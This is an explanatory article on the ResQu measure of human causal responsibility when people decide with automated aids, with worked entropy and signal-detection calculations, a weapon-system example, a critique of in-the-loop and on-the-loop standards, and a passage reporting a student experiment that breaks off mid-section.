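# Measuring human responsibility in decisions shared with automated systems

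## What is measured, and the tools for measuring it

In research on automation, human causal responsibility is the part that a person's actions play in a result that the person and an automated system produce together. It becomes an issue wherever software classifies a case or recommends an action and a person makes the final decision, as in hospitals, cockpits, industrial control rooms and some weapon systems. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over who should answer for such results. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed quantifying the human part with the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) measure, which is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once an observer knows everything the automation did.

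As a first example, a factory inspector must accept or reject parts, some of which are defective. Defective parts tend to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlap, so the inspector can't be certain whether a part is defective just by looking at it. Beside each part, an automated aid (a system that classifies a case or recommends an action and leaves the final choice to a person) shows a red light for "defective" or a green light for "intact". The inspector looks at both the part and the light before deciding. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave students a simulated version of this job.

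When the light is red and the inspector rejects the part, the inspector's share of that decision depends on how much the light determines the inspector's choices. If the inspector rejects after every red light and accepts after every green one, a wire from the light to the button would sort the parts in the same way, even though the inspector is free to press the other button. At the other extreme, if the inspector never looks at the light, it has no effect on the decisions. Most people who work with such aids fall somewhere in between.

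### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish several senses of "responsible", which Karin Boxer explains in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had role responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that his position gave him duties for which he had to answer. He had causal responsibility for the loss of the ship, because he brought it about by getting drunk every night on his last voyage. He always blamed the winter storms, which is also a causal claim, since a storm can wreck a ship without having duties or legal liability. The courts found him criminally negligent and liable for the loss of life and property, which is legal responsibility. He also bears moral responsibility for the deaths, meaning that people may rightly blame him. Hart included a further sense, the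 mental capacity to answer for one's conduct, which work on automated aids generally assumes the operator has.

A person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. In Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a visitor knocks over a valuable vase because a running child crashes into him. He is partly the cause of the breakage but is not to blame for it. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) begins with three police marksmen who shot dead an armed barrister during a siege in London. They caused his death, but the inquest found that they had fired lawfully. Legal responsibility can also exist without moral responsibility. Duff's example is a British drugs law of 1964 under which a person was guilty of possession even if he reasonably believed the drug was baking powder.

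The ResQu measure concerns only causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, present it as a measure of what the person contributes on average over many future events. The inspector's ResQu value would describe how he works with this aid over a long run of parts. A court could not use it to determine who caused one particular part to be discarded, let alone whom to blame. An inspector who contributes almost nothing because the aid is excellent could have the same value as one who is asleep.

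### The responsibility gap and the loop

A person with role responsibility usually has causal responsibility too, because organisations usually give people the means to carry out their duties. Automation can separate the two, and Douer and Meyer describe three ways. The operator may lack the authority to act. The operator may have the authority but face a system too opaque to judge. Or the operator may have both the authority and the understanding but still change outcomes very little, because their actions seldom make a difference. In all three cases, the law may hold the operator fully responsible for harm they could hardly have prevented.

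Writers call the resulting problem the responsibility gap, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises it, is that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this too narrow. They count four gaps:

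- in culpability, when nobody can fairly take the blame for a wrong;
- in moral accountability, when people cannot explain their own decisions, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis;
- in public accountability, when an agency cannot explain its decisions to citizens;
- in active responsibility, when the people who build or use a system do not see or act on their duty to prevent harm.

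They add that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning. Douer and Meyer use "responsibility gap" to mean the lack of any accepted way to divide causal responsibility between the person and the system. Their measure could close only this last gap, since calculating that a doctor had a 40% share of the responsibility for a diagnosis would not enable the doctor to explain it.

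Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep a human "in the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force by itself, while an operator supervises and can override it. In the factory, an inspector who must press a button before a part goes anywhere is in the loop. One who watches a machine sort the parts, and can stop the belt, is on the loop. If the person does nothing, the action is blocked in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

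Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on how the process is defined. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should drop this vocabulary altogether, uses the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and the decision to switch the cruise control on, but on the loop, while making the same movements, if the process is only the regulation of speed and distance. DiNapoli's other complaint is more serious for the inspector's case: the terms set no minimum for what the human must contribute. Human Rights Watch had already encountered this problem, and it classed on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous where supervision was too limited to count. Douer and Meyer offer their measure as an answer to how limited is too limited, on the premise that meaningful human control requires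 the person to have at least some causal responsibility for the outcome. This is hard to dispute as a necessary condition, but it is a weak one, since a person could affect outcomes a good deal by intervening at random.

### Entropy: uncertainty in bits

To give a person's share a number, one needs a unit for uncertainty. Information theory has one, the bit, and a measure, Claude Shannon's entropy. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

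H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower, at about 0.47 bits (0.9 × 0.15 for heads plus 0.1 × 3.32 for tails). A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for somebody who knows Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y).

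Suppose someone tosses the fair coin behind a screen and an assistant calls out the result, correctly nine times in ten. The chance of heads is then 90% after a call of "heads" and 10% after a call of "tails". Either way, the listener is as uncertain as with the biased coin, so the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits, and the call has removed 0.53 of the original one bit. The conditional entropy would be zero if the assistant were always right and one bit if the calls were random.

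For the inspector, X is the choice to accept or reject and Y is the colour of the light. If the inspector always follows the light, the colour determines the choice, and the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is zero. If the choice is statistically independent of the light, knowing the colour does not reduce the uncertainty about the choice, and H(X|Y) equals the full entropy H(X). The ResQu measure for this case is H(X|Y) divided by H(X), so it runs from 0 to 1.

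Conditional entropy reflects association, whatever its cause. For example, if two parts in five are defective, the aid and the inspector each classify seven parts in eight correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and the inspector never looks at the aid's light, the inspector will still agree with the light most of the time because both are responding to the same part. The entropy of the inspector's choice is about 0.98 bits, and knowing the light's state reduces it to about 0.75. Nearly a quarter of the uncertainty is gone, though the light had no influence on the inspector. This is why Douer and Meyer speak of the *unique* human contribution. Work the person does well does not count towards it if the aid would have done that work equally well, so a low value does not prove that the person deferred to the aid.

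### Signal detection: one kind of evidence, two thresholds

Entropy describes how closely choices follow the light. To determine how closely they *ought* to follow it, Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions on ambiguous evidence. The signal is the thing to detect, here a defect, and everything else is noise. When plotted, the lengths of the intact parts form a bell curve. The lengths of the defective parts form another bell curve of the same width, further to the right, and the two overlap.

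The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the detection sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"). At a d' of zero the curves coincide and the inspector can only guess. With a threshold halfway between the peaks, an inspector with a d' of 1 classifies about 69% of parts of either kind correctly, and an inspector with a d' of 2.3 about 87%. The aid has its own sensitivity, which may be higher or lower than the inspector's.

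The threshold is a separate thing from the sensitivity. Two inspectors with equally good eyes can differ in how much evidence they want before they call a part defective. That is the response criterion, and where it should lie depends on how common defects are and on what each outcome is worth. There are four outcomes, and Douer and Meyer's simulated factory attached these points to them:

| | Part is defective | Part is intact |
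|---|---|---|
| Inspector rejects | True positive: +1 | False positive: −1 |
| Inspector accepts | False negative: −2 | True negative: +1 |

A defective part that reaches a customer costs more than a good part in the bin. The theory expresses the criterion as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times more common a given length must be among defective parts than among intact ones before the inspector should reject. With P for the proportion of defective parts and V for the value of each outcome (TN for true negative, and so on), the best criterion is

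β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)].

In the simulated factory, 40% of parts were defective. The first bracket is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the second is 2/3, so β* equals 1, and an inspector working alone should put the cutoff where the two curves cross. Defective parts are less common than good ones, which is a reason to be cautious about rejecting parts, but missing a defect is worse than rejecting a good part, and with these figures the two effects cancel out.

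An aid with a d' of 2.3 raises the probability of a defect from 40% to 82% after a red light and lowers it to 9% after a green light. Putting these values into the formula in place of P gives two values of β*. After a red light, β* drops to about one-seventh, so the inspector should reject the part unless its length is at least seven times more typical of an intact part. After a green light, β* rises to about 7, so the inspector should accept the part unless its length is at least seven times more typical of a defective one. A good aid should therefore lead its user to hold two cutoffs for declaring a defect, a lenient one after an alarm and a strict one when there is no alarm. A user who keeps the same cutoff whatever the light is ignoring the aid, and the further apart the two cutoffs are, the more weight the light has in the decision.

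The best distance between the cutoffs depends on how well the inspector can judge parts without the aid. For an inspector with a d' of 1, the best cutoffs are 3.9 standard deviations apart, so the inspector should overrule this aid on only about 2 parts in 100. For an inspector with a d' of 2.3, they are 1.7 standard deviations apart, and the inspector should overrule it on about 10 parts in 100.

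People may also respond differently to the two lights. Researchers call the response to an alarm "compliance" and the response to its absence "reliance", and treat them as partly independent. Someone annoyed by false alarms may ignore a red light and still trust a green one completely.

### What the inspector should do, does and reports

Douer and Meyer distinguish three quantities that are all ordinarily called "the human's responsibility". Theoretical responsibility is the ResQu value for a person who uses the aid optimally, with the right two criteria and full knowledge of the aid's accuracy. It can be calculated from the two sensitivities, the frequency of defects and the payoffs, without observing anyone. Measured responsibility is the ResQu value calculated from a real person's choices. Subjective responsibility is how much responsibility people say they or someone else had, usually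 on a rating scale. The ratings have no unit that matches a share of entropy, so researchers can test whether they rise and fall with the calculated values, but not whether a 5 out of 7 is correct.

Comparing measured responsibility with its theoretical value can show that a high measurement reflects poor use of the aid rather than diligence. If the best use of the aid would leave the inspector a small share of the responsibility but the inspector takes a large one, the inspector is replacing good classifications with worse ones, as some of Douer and Meyer's participants did.

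Over-intervention means intervening more than would give the best expected result, given the abilities of person and system and the consequences of errors. The opposite error is automation bias, which Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. A narrower definition is more useful here: following an automated system when the available evidence should have led the person to override it (reject or reverse its choice).

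Over-intervention and automation bias can both occur under the same green light. If a part's length is three times more typical of defective parts than of intact ones, an inspector judging by eye alone should reject it. With the green light, however, the probability of a defect is only about 22%. Accepting then earns a third of a point on average and rejecting loses more than half a point, so rejecting is over-intervention. If the length is twenty times more typical of defective parts, the probability rises to about 66%. Rejecting is then the better choice, and an inspector who accepts because the light is green shows automation bias. Neither judgment depends on whether the part later proves sound, so an inspector who is wrong to overrule the aid may still get a good result by luck.

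Regulators have so far paid more attention to over-reliance on automated systems than to overriding them too often. Under the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), overseers must remain aware of automation bias and have the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to press a stop button. The provision contains no warning about overriding too often. Designers do worry about it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that users should not have to intervene routinely and should not trust a system beyond its reliability. Counting overrides cannot show which of the two problems a workplace has. For example, an inspector who overrules the aid on 6 parts in 100 is doing so too often if their d' is 1, but not often enough if it is 2.3.

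## Calculating responsibility: a weapon system that needs a person's approval

Douer and Meyer first applied their measure to a weapon system. The system scans an area, classifies each object it detects as a target or as "noise" (an object that resembles a legitimate target but isn't one), and carries out the attack itself after an operator has had the chance to decide. They chose a weapon because the public is particularly concerned about responsibility for its use. Otherwise, the operator is in the same position as the factory inspector, who also has an automated aid's classification, some evidence of their own and the final decision.

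### From sensors to action

The model combines two older ones. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work with automation into four stages, and a person, a machine or both can carry out each stage. Conant described a system of interacting parts as a network that passes information, which makes it possible to measure in bits how much each part depends on the others. In the combined model, X stands for what the person does at each stage, Y for what the automation does, and Z for the resulting action.

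| Stage | Automation | Person | In the weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Y₁ … Yₘ | X₁ … Xₘ | The aid reads one property of the object and the operator another |
| Analysing it | Yₐ | Xₐ | Each estimates how likely the object is to be a target |
| Selecting an action | Yₛ | Xₛ | The aid says "target" or "noise"; the operator chooses to engage or abort |
| Carrying it out | Z | Z | The system attacks or holds fire |

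Human responsibility for the action is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the system will attack, for an observer who knows nothing about the object. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows everything the automation measured, calculated and selected. The model leaves out random faults in the machinery, so this remaining uncertainty can come only from the person.

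In the weapon system the operator has the final say, so Z is the same as the operator's choice, X. The operator learns only one thing from the automation, its classification Y. The formula therefore shrinks to

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. (Anyone checking the sums should know that Douer and Meyer's laboratory paper misprints the last numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X).) This ratio equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of how well one variable predicts another. Some of the measure's odder results come from this, because predicting a choice is different from influencing it.

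The short formula also gives the person slightly more responsibility than the long one, because it leaves out the aid's raw sensor readings. Those readings would help an observer guess what the object is, and so what the operator will do. The difference is small in the calculation below, where the short formula gives 11.8%. Even an observer who knew for certain which objects were targets would get 10.4%.

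### What the weapon example assumes

Douer and Meyer consider two versions of the weapon. In the first, a human in the loop must authorise any attack on an object the aid has classified as a target. In the second, a human on the loop can abort such an attack. In both versions, the operator can also order an attack on an object the aid has classified as noise.

The calculation uses signal detection theory, with its two overlapping bell curves, to obtain probabilities. It also assumes that the designers and the operator attach the same values to the four possible outcomes, and that those values do not depend on what the aid recommended. A third assumption is that, for any given kind of object, the aid's errors are unrelated to the operator's. This may hold if one uses an optical image and the other an electromagnetic signature. The last assumption is that the operator is rational and knows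 the aid's accuracy and threshold.

The model also assumes that the performance of the person and the aid stays constant, which rules out learning and fatigue, and it does not account for the time a decision takes. Where performance changes, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the values stabilize.

In real organisations, an outcome's value often depends on the aid's advice, contrary to the model's assumption. An employee may face worse consequences for a wrong decision if it went against a warning. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the example of bank staff whose decisions on fraud alerts reflect a fear of losing professional status and their supervisor's trust. Cautious employees like these would follow the aid more often than the model predicts and have a smaller share of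 the responsibility.

### One calculation from start to finish

This example uses the numbers from the simulated factory, for which Douer and Meyer report a theoretical responsibility of 12%, but replaces "defective" with "target" and "reject" with "engage". Two in five objects are targets. A correct decision earns 1 point, attacking a non-target loses 1 and missing a target loses 2. The aid's sensitivity (d') is 2.3 and the operator's is 1.

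1. **How often the aid raises an alarm.** With these payoffs the best threshold for the aid lies halfway between the two curves. It then classifies 87.5% of targets correctly and mistakes 12.5% of noise for targets. It raises an alarm in 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 42.5% of cases.

2. **What an alarm is worth.** After an alarm the probability of a target is 0.350/0.425, or 82.3%. After silence it is 0.050/0.575, or 8.7%.

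3. **Where the operator should put the cutoffs.** Entering these probabilities in the formula for β* gives 0.143 after an alarm and 6.99 after silence. The cutoff is ln β*/d' from the midpoint between the curves, which is 1.95 standard deviations below it after an alarm and 1.95 above it after silence. The centre of the noise curve is half a standard deviation below the midpoint. Measured from there, the two cutoffs are −1.45 and 2.45.

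4. **What the operator then does.** After an alarm, the operator engages 99.3% of the targets and 92.6% of the noise, which averages 98.1%. After silence, the operator engages 7.4% of the targets and 0.7% of the noise, an average of 1.3%.

5. **The uncertainty that remains.** A choice that goes one way 98.1% of the time has an entropy of 0.136 bits. One that goes one way 98.7% of the time has 0.101 bits. Weighted by how often the aid raises an alarm and stays silent, these give H(X|Y) = 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101 = 0.116 bits.

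6. **The share.** Over all objects the operator engages 42.4%, so H(X) is 0.983 bits. The operator's responsibility is 0.116/0.983, or 11.8%.

The operator overrules the aid on only 156 objects in 10,000, so the 12% is not the share of cases that the operator decides. The operator is right on 93 of these objects and wrong on 63, which raises the proportion of correct decisions from 87.5% to 87.8%. The share of entropy is much larger than either the share of decisions changed or the gain in accuracy because rare departures from a pattern are hard to predict, so each one adds a lot of uncertainty.

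The payoffs are strange for a weapon, since missing a target is penalized more than attacking the wrong object. They affect the result, but only slightly as long as the operator and the designers share them. If the penalty for attacking noise is 100 points instead of 1, the operator's share falls to about 9%. If only one object in five is a target, as in Douer and Meyer's own weapon example, the share is about 11%. Douer and Meyer also found in their sensitivity analysis that such changes leave their main conclusions intact.

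### The ratio of the two sensitivities

Douer and Meyer derive two general propositions. The first is that responsibility rises with the operator's sensitivity and falls with the aid's. Each cutoff lies ln β*/d' from the midpoint, so a more sensitive operator should move the two cutoffs closer together and give the aid's output less weight. When the aid is more sensitive, its alarms and silences are more conclusive, so the best cutoffs are farther apart and the operator should go along with the aid more often.

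The second proposition concerns the ratio R, the aid's sensitivity divided by the operator's, when both have the same payoffs. The operator's responsibility approaches 0 as R grows without limit, and approaches 1 as R shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on the fact that two detectors with unrelated errors have a combined sensitivity of at most √(d'₁² + d'₂²). For an aid with a d' of 2.3 and an operator with a d' of 1, this limit is 2.5, and the pair cannot quite reach it because the aid passes on only a yes or a no. When the aid is far more sensitive than the operator, the limit is barely above the aid's own sensitivity, so a rational operator has almost no reason to depart from its advice.

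The first limit is sound, but the second needs a condition that Douer and Meyer do not state. They reason that an operator much better than the aid will ignore it, so the operator's choices will be independent of its classifications. But an operator who ignores the aid responds to the same object as the aid does, so the choices and classifications can still be correlated. This table gives the four theoretical values that Douer and Meyer calculated for the factory task, and its bottom row adds an infallible operator, whose sensitivity is infinite and for whom R is therefore zero.

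| | Aid with d' of 1 | Aid with d' of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with d' of 1 | 69% | 12% |
| Operator with d' of 2.3 | 87% | 47% |
| Operator who is never wrong | 89% | 55% |

The operator's responsibility approaches 100% only if the aid's sensitivity falls to zero. Even a perfect operator has little more than half of the responsibility when the aid is good.

For practical use, Douer and Meyer plotted the operator's responsibility against R, the ratio of the aid's sensitivity to the operator's, for sensitivities between 0.6 and 3, with one object in five a target. Responsibility is below 20% when the aid is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The operator has almost full responsibility when the aid is less than a third as sensitive. These results are read from the plot, not proved, and the last one holds because,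 in the plotted range, any aid that much less sensitive than its operator is a poor one.

A ratio near 1 is much less informative. It shows that the operator and the aid perform about equally well, but the operator's share could still be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The share is between 40% and 60% if both are good, and between 60% and 80% if both are poor, because a poor aid's advice is hardly worth following.

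### When operator and designers have different priorities

An aid's threshold reflects someone's view of which errors matter. Suppose the designers care far more than the operator about missing a target and set the aid's criterion at 0.03 instead of 1, while its sensitivity stays at 2.3. The aid now catches 99.6% of targets but also raises an alarm for 65% of the noise. If it raises no alarm, there is almost certainly no target. But it raises an alarm in nearly four cases out of five, and because only about half of those alarms are true, the operator has to rely on their own observation. According to Douer and Meyer, the theoretical responsibility of an operator with a d' of 1 rises from 12% to 73%.

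In the weapon paper, Douer and Meyer found that the effect of a difference in criteria depends on whether the operator or the aid is the better detector. If the aid is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of responsibility is under 10% when their criteria match and rises to between 40% and 50% when the criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. If the operator is three times as sensitive as the aid, the operator's responsibility is high whatever the aid's criterion. The effect is largest when the aid is only slightly better than the operator and neither is very good.

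Douer and Meyer call this result non-intuitive, since the operator relies less on an aid with far better detection abilities. If a regulation set a high minimum responsibility score, a manufacturer could meet it by supplying an aid with a badly set threshold. With the mismatched aid, the operator and aid together can decide correctly in at most about 75% of cases, compared with 88% when their criteria match.

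### Coin-tossers, contrarians and people who would have agreed anyway

The measure gives stranger results for operators who do not behave rationally. An operator who tosses a fair coin for every object, without looking at the object or the aid's verdict, has 100% responsibility. This is because the verdict does not help predict the toss, so H(X|Y) equals H(X). With the same aid, the operator who is never wrong has 55% responsibility.

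The infallible operator scores low because this operator and a good aid agree on seven objects in eight. The inspector in the previous section who never looks at the light scores about 77% for the same reason. Neither person's decisions depend on the aid, so the 45% and 23% missing from their scores do not measure the aid's contribution.

This undermines Douer and Meyer's claim that the measure can "divide causal responsibility between humans and machines". The measure isolates one party's unique share and leaves the common share unassigned. Reversing the formula to calculate the aid's unique share means measuring how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who knows everything the operator did. Whenever the operator has the final say, that uncertainty is zero, so the aid would have no unique share, however closely the operator followed it.

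An operator who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends has a responsibility of 0, because the recommendation completely determines the choice. Yet this operator turns a system that is right about 87.5% of objects into one that is wrong about 87.5% of them. Douer and Meyer explain a value of 0 by saying that the same outcomes would have come about without human involvement. That is true when the operator always agrees with the aid, but not when the operator always disagrees. Entropy measures how predictable a choice is, so swapping the labels "engage" and "abort" does not change it.

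An operator could plausibly refuse every attack, and the measure would then be undefined. Because the choice never varies, H(X) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero, even though the operator alone has determined that nobody is attacked.

A more realistic difficulty is that the measure assigns little responsibility for rare corrections, even important ones. If an aid is so accurate that the operator has to reverse only one classification in 10,000, and always does so correctly, the operator's responsibility is about 0.15%. But if the object in that one case is an airliner, most people would think the operator had done something important. Payoffs affect the ResQu calculation only by determining where a rational operator sets the cutoffs. Once the choices are made, the calculation treats an override that saves a hundred lives the same as one that saves a missile.

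Some of these cases are weaker objections given what Douer and Meyer say the measure is for. It gives the average unique contribution over many cases, and in their laboratory paper they add that they do not "prescribe, recommend or criticize" ways of involving people. On that reading, the coin-tosser's 100% is correct, because the coin and not the aid determines which objects the system attacks. The measure does not assess whether the decisions are good, and Douer and Meyer later proposed a separate measure of how reasonable a single action was. People who would have agreed with the aid anyway are also not a problem for the measure, because it is meant to count only the unique part of their contribution.

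Theoretical responsibility describes an operator who makes the best use of the aid, so it excludes the odd operators. They appear only when a researcher calculates measured responsibility from observed choices. The researcher can often identify them by comparing the two values. For example, a coin-tosser has a measured responsibility of 100% where a rational operator would have 12%. But with a poor aid, a capable operator should have 87%, so the coin-tosser's 100% looks like mild overconfidence. The researcher could then detect the problem only from a record of correct and incorrect decisions.

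The score of zero for a contrarian, who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends, is harder to justify. A measure of causal contribution should register someone who reverses every outcome, but the ResQu measure cannot, because it doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened without the operator. Counterfactual measures, which researchers use mostly for single events, make that comparison. The problem is limited in practice, since measured scores near zero nearly always come from people who follow the aid. Still, a score of zero shows only that the aid's output predicts the operator's choices, and an investigator would have to check whether the operator followed the aid or did the opposite.

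### A human in the loop who contributes nothing

One of Douer and Meyer's two policy conclusions is that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee a meaningful contribution. Their clearest illustration, taken from Horowitz and Scharre, is an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise a shot every time a light comes on. The operator has no other information, so the light determines the choice and the operator's responsibility is zero. Responsibility can also be zero for a person who has their own information. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied a dairy control room where the best policy was to obey every alert, even when the worker suspected that it was false, so the worker's calculated responsibility was zero.

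*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) supports this conclusion, though it starts from a different idea of causation. The paper proposes a more precise definition, in which a person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. It calls the first role constitutive and the second corrective. The operator in the isolated room has a constitutive role, because no shot is possible unless someone presses the button, and in this sense the operator's causal role could hardly be greater.

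Both descriptions of the operator are right, because the weapon would never fire without the operator, but the operator has no effect on which objects it fires at. The ResQu measure covers only the operator's effect on which objects are fired at. Baum and Laux agree that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even in a constitutive position. They hold that overseers can reduce risk substantially only if they are systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, and are in a position to do so.

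The two papers also make similar complaints about European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Organisations can comply by adding a person who approves what the system recommends. Douer and Meyer expect that person's responsibility to be minimal. Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight is the better standard, because a perfunctory approval would not satisfy it.

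Baum and Laux differ from the ResQu model on how to assess a person who watches carefully and never needs to step in. The ResQu value for this person is zero, the same as for someone who has fallen asleep. Baum and Laux accept that where the person's approval is not required, such watching has no causal effect on any particular output. They still consider it a large part of effective oversight, because the watcher would have stopped a defective output. The airliner case supports their view. A low ResQu value shows that the operator seldom changes the result, which may be because the operator's control is only nominal or because the system is reliable and the operator competent.

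### In the loop and on the loop with the same score

Douer and Meyer also conclude that control in the loop and control on the loop can involve the same level of responsibility. In both versions of the weapon, the operator compares the same evidence with the same two cutoffs and reaches the same decision. The only difference is whether that decision requires pressing a button or leaving it alone. X, Y and Z are therefore the same in both versions, and so is the ratio.

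Baum and Laux hold that requiring a person's approval differs in kind from allowing a person to veto. They point to a well-known ten-level scale of automation that places the two only one small step apart. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

The disagreement is about what happens when the operator does not decide. Douer and Meyer explicitly neglect time, and therefore the possibility that an operator is too busy or too slow to respond. The two arrangements have the same score only if the operator responds to every case. Suppose the operator in the worked example responds to only half of the objects, at random. If the operator is on the loop, the system acts on the aid's output for the other half, and the operator's responsibility drops from 12% to about 7%. If the operator is in the loop,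 the system holds fire for the other half, and responsibility rises to about 61%.

Most of the 61% comes from attacks that didn't happen because nobody was paying attention, so the figure is not strong evidence of human control. The gate's advantage is that an inattentive operator doesn't let the weapon fire, as they would with a switch. Anyone worried about unlawful killing therefore has good reason to prefer the gate, whatever the operator's average contribution. The switch may be preferable in missile defence, where holding fire can be fatal.

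### What this means for meaningful human control

Campaigners, diplomats and researchers use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard that autonomous weapons should meet. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research helped promote it. According to Douer and Meyer, the aim is for commanders and operators to have enough information to make conscious decisions and to be able to intervene if necessary. They argue that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile" as a way to achieve this.

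The criticism applies more to some policies than to others. British policy, as they report it, was that no offensive system should attack targets without involving a human. The operator who follows the light in the isolated room would satisfy that wording. The 2012 US directive they quote instead requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapon uses force. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. An operator who mechanically follows a light exercises no judgment, so the isolated room does not meet the American standard unless somebody else has exercised that judgment beforehand.

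That somebody could be the commander, whom the weapon model leaves out. A commander decides where and for how long the system may search, which affects the proportion of real targets among the objects it encounters. Designers, or the organisation that deploys the weapon, decide how much evidence the aid requires. The ResQu calculation treats these decisions as fixed numbers, such as the proportion of targets and the aid's criterion, so it assigns no share of responsibility to the people who made them. The 12% is therefore only the operator's share, and much of the rest may reflect other people's choices. Baum and Laux would count some of these choices as "anticipatory" human control, provided that people set the limits for a particular deployment and revise them based on how the system behaves.

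The operator may also be less independent of the aid than the model assumes. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment separately from the system from those who rely on the system to form one, such as a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software draws them on the image. An operator whose targeting display already outlines the aid's candidates may be closer to the surgeon. In that case, the operator's evidence is no longer separate from the aid's, and the two are likely to err on the same cases. The operator then adds less than the measured sensitivity suggests, and a calculation that treats the errors as unrelated will overstate the operator's theoretical share.

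Douer and Meyer expect the problem to grow as weapons improve, and they present a choice between fully autonomous systems and limits on autonomy. They think a compromise between the two risks keeping people involved only to satisfy regulations. These people may serve as "moral crumple zones", who take the moral and legal blame when the system fails although they could do little to prevent the failure.

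Their own model suggests that the middle way can achieve more than this. If the operator in the worked example had evidence good enough to raise the operator's d' from 1 to 2.3, the operator's share of responsibility would rise from 12% to 47% and the proportion of correct decisions from 88% to 93%. A second sensor that the aid does not use, or more time to look, might achieve this. As the aid improves, the operator would need ever better evidence to keep the same share, and at some point providing it may become impossible. Until then, a regulator could reasonably ask a manufacturer what information the operator has that the aid lacks.

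## Testing the calculation: people sorting items with an automated aid

The calculated values are for an operator who knows exactly how accurate the aid is and sets both cutoffs accordingly. Real operators may behave very differently. Douer and Meyer ran two experiments with the simulated factory, comparing the calculated values with what students did and with how responsible they felt.

### Four pairings of person and aid

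The 60 participants in the first experiment were Israeli students, most of them engineering undergraduates. The experiment used the lights, points and proportion of defects described earlier. Each item appeared as a rectangle of a certain length, and participants received immediate feedback on their performance.

The lengths determined how hard the items were to judge. One group saw intact and defective items whose lengths overlapped only a little, for a d' of 2.3. The other group saw lengths that overlapped much more, for a d' of 1. The "less accurate" participants were therefore people given a harder task, not people with less ability. Every participant made 100 decisions with an aid that had a d' of 1 and 100 with an aid that had a d' of 2.3, and the order of the aids varied. Both aids used the response criterion that was best for the participants.

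| Participant's d' | Aid's d' | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | +8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | +34 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | −2 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | +13 |

The model correctly predicted the direction of both effects but overestimated their sizes. Participants took a smaller share with the better aid and a larger share when they could judge the items well themselves, and both effects were statistically significant. Averaged over the two groups, the better aid lowered the participants' share by 28 points, compared with a predicted drop of nearly 50. The easier version of the task raised the share by 11 points, compared with a predicted rise of more than 25.

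Douer and Meyer describe the predictions as generally quite accurate, with one exception. Less accurate participants with the good aid should have left nearly everything to it, but they took almost four times the share the model predicted. The 13-point difference in the last row, also with the good aid, is too large to ignore as well.

### Worse than the aid alone

A high measured share could be harmless if the extra interventions were good ones. To check this, one can treat the person and the aid as a single detector and calculate its sensitivity from the final decisions:

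combined d' = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the less accurate participants with the good aid, the combined sensitivity was 2.0. The aid's own sensitivity was 2.3, so these participants would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and pressed whichever button the light indicated.

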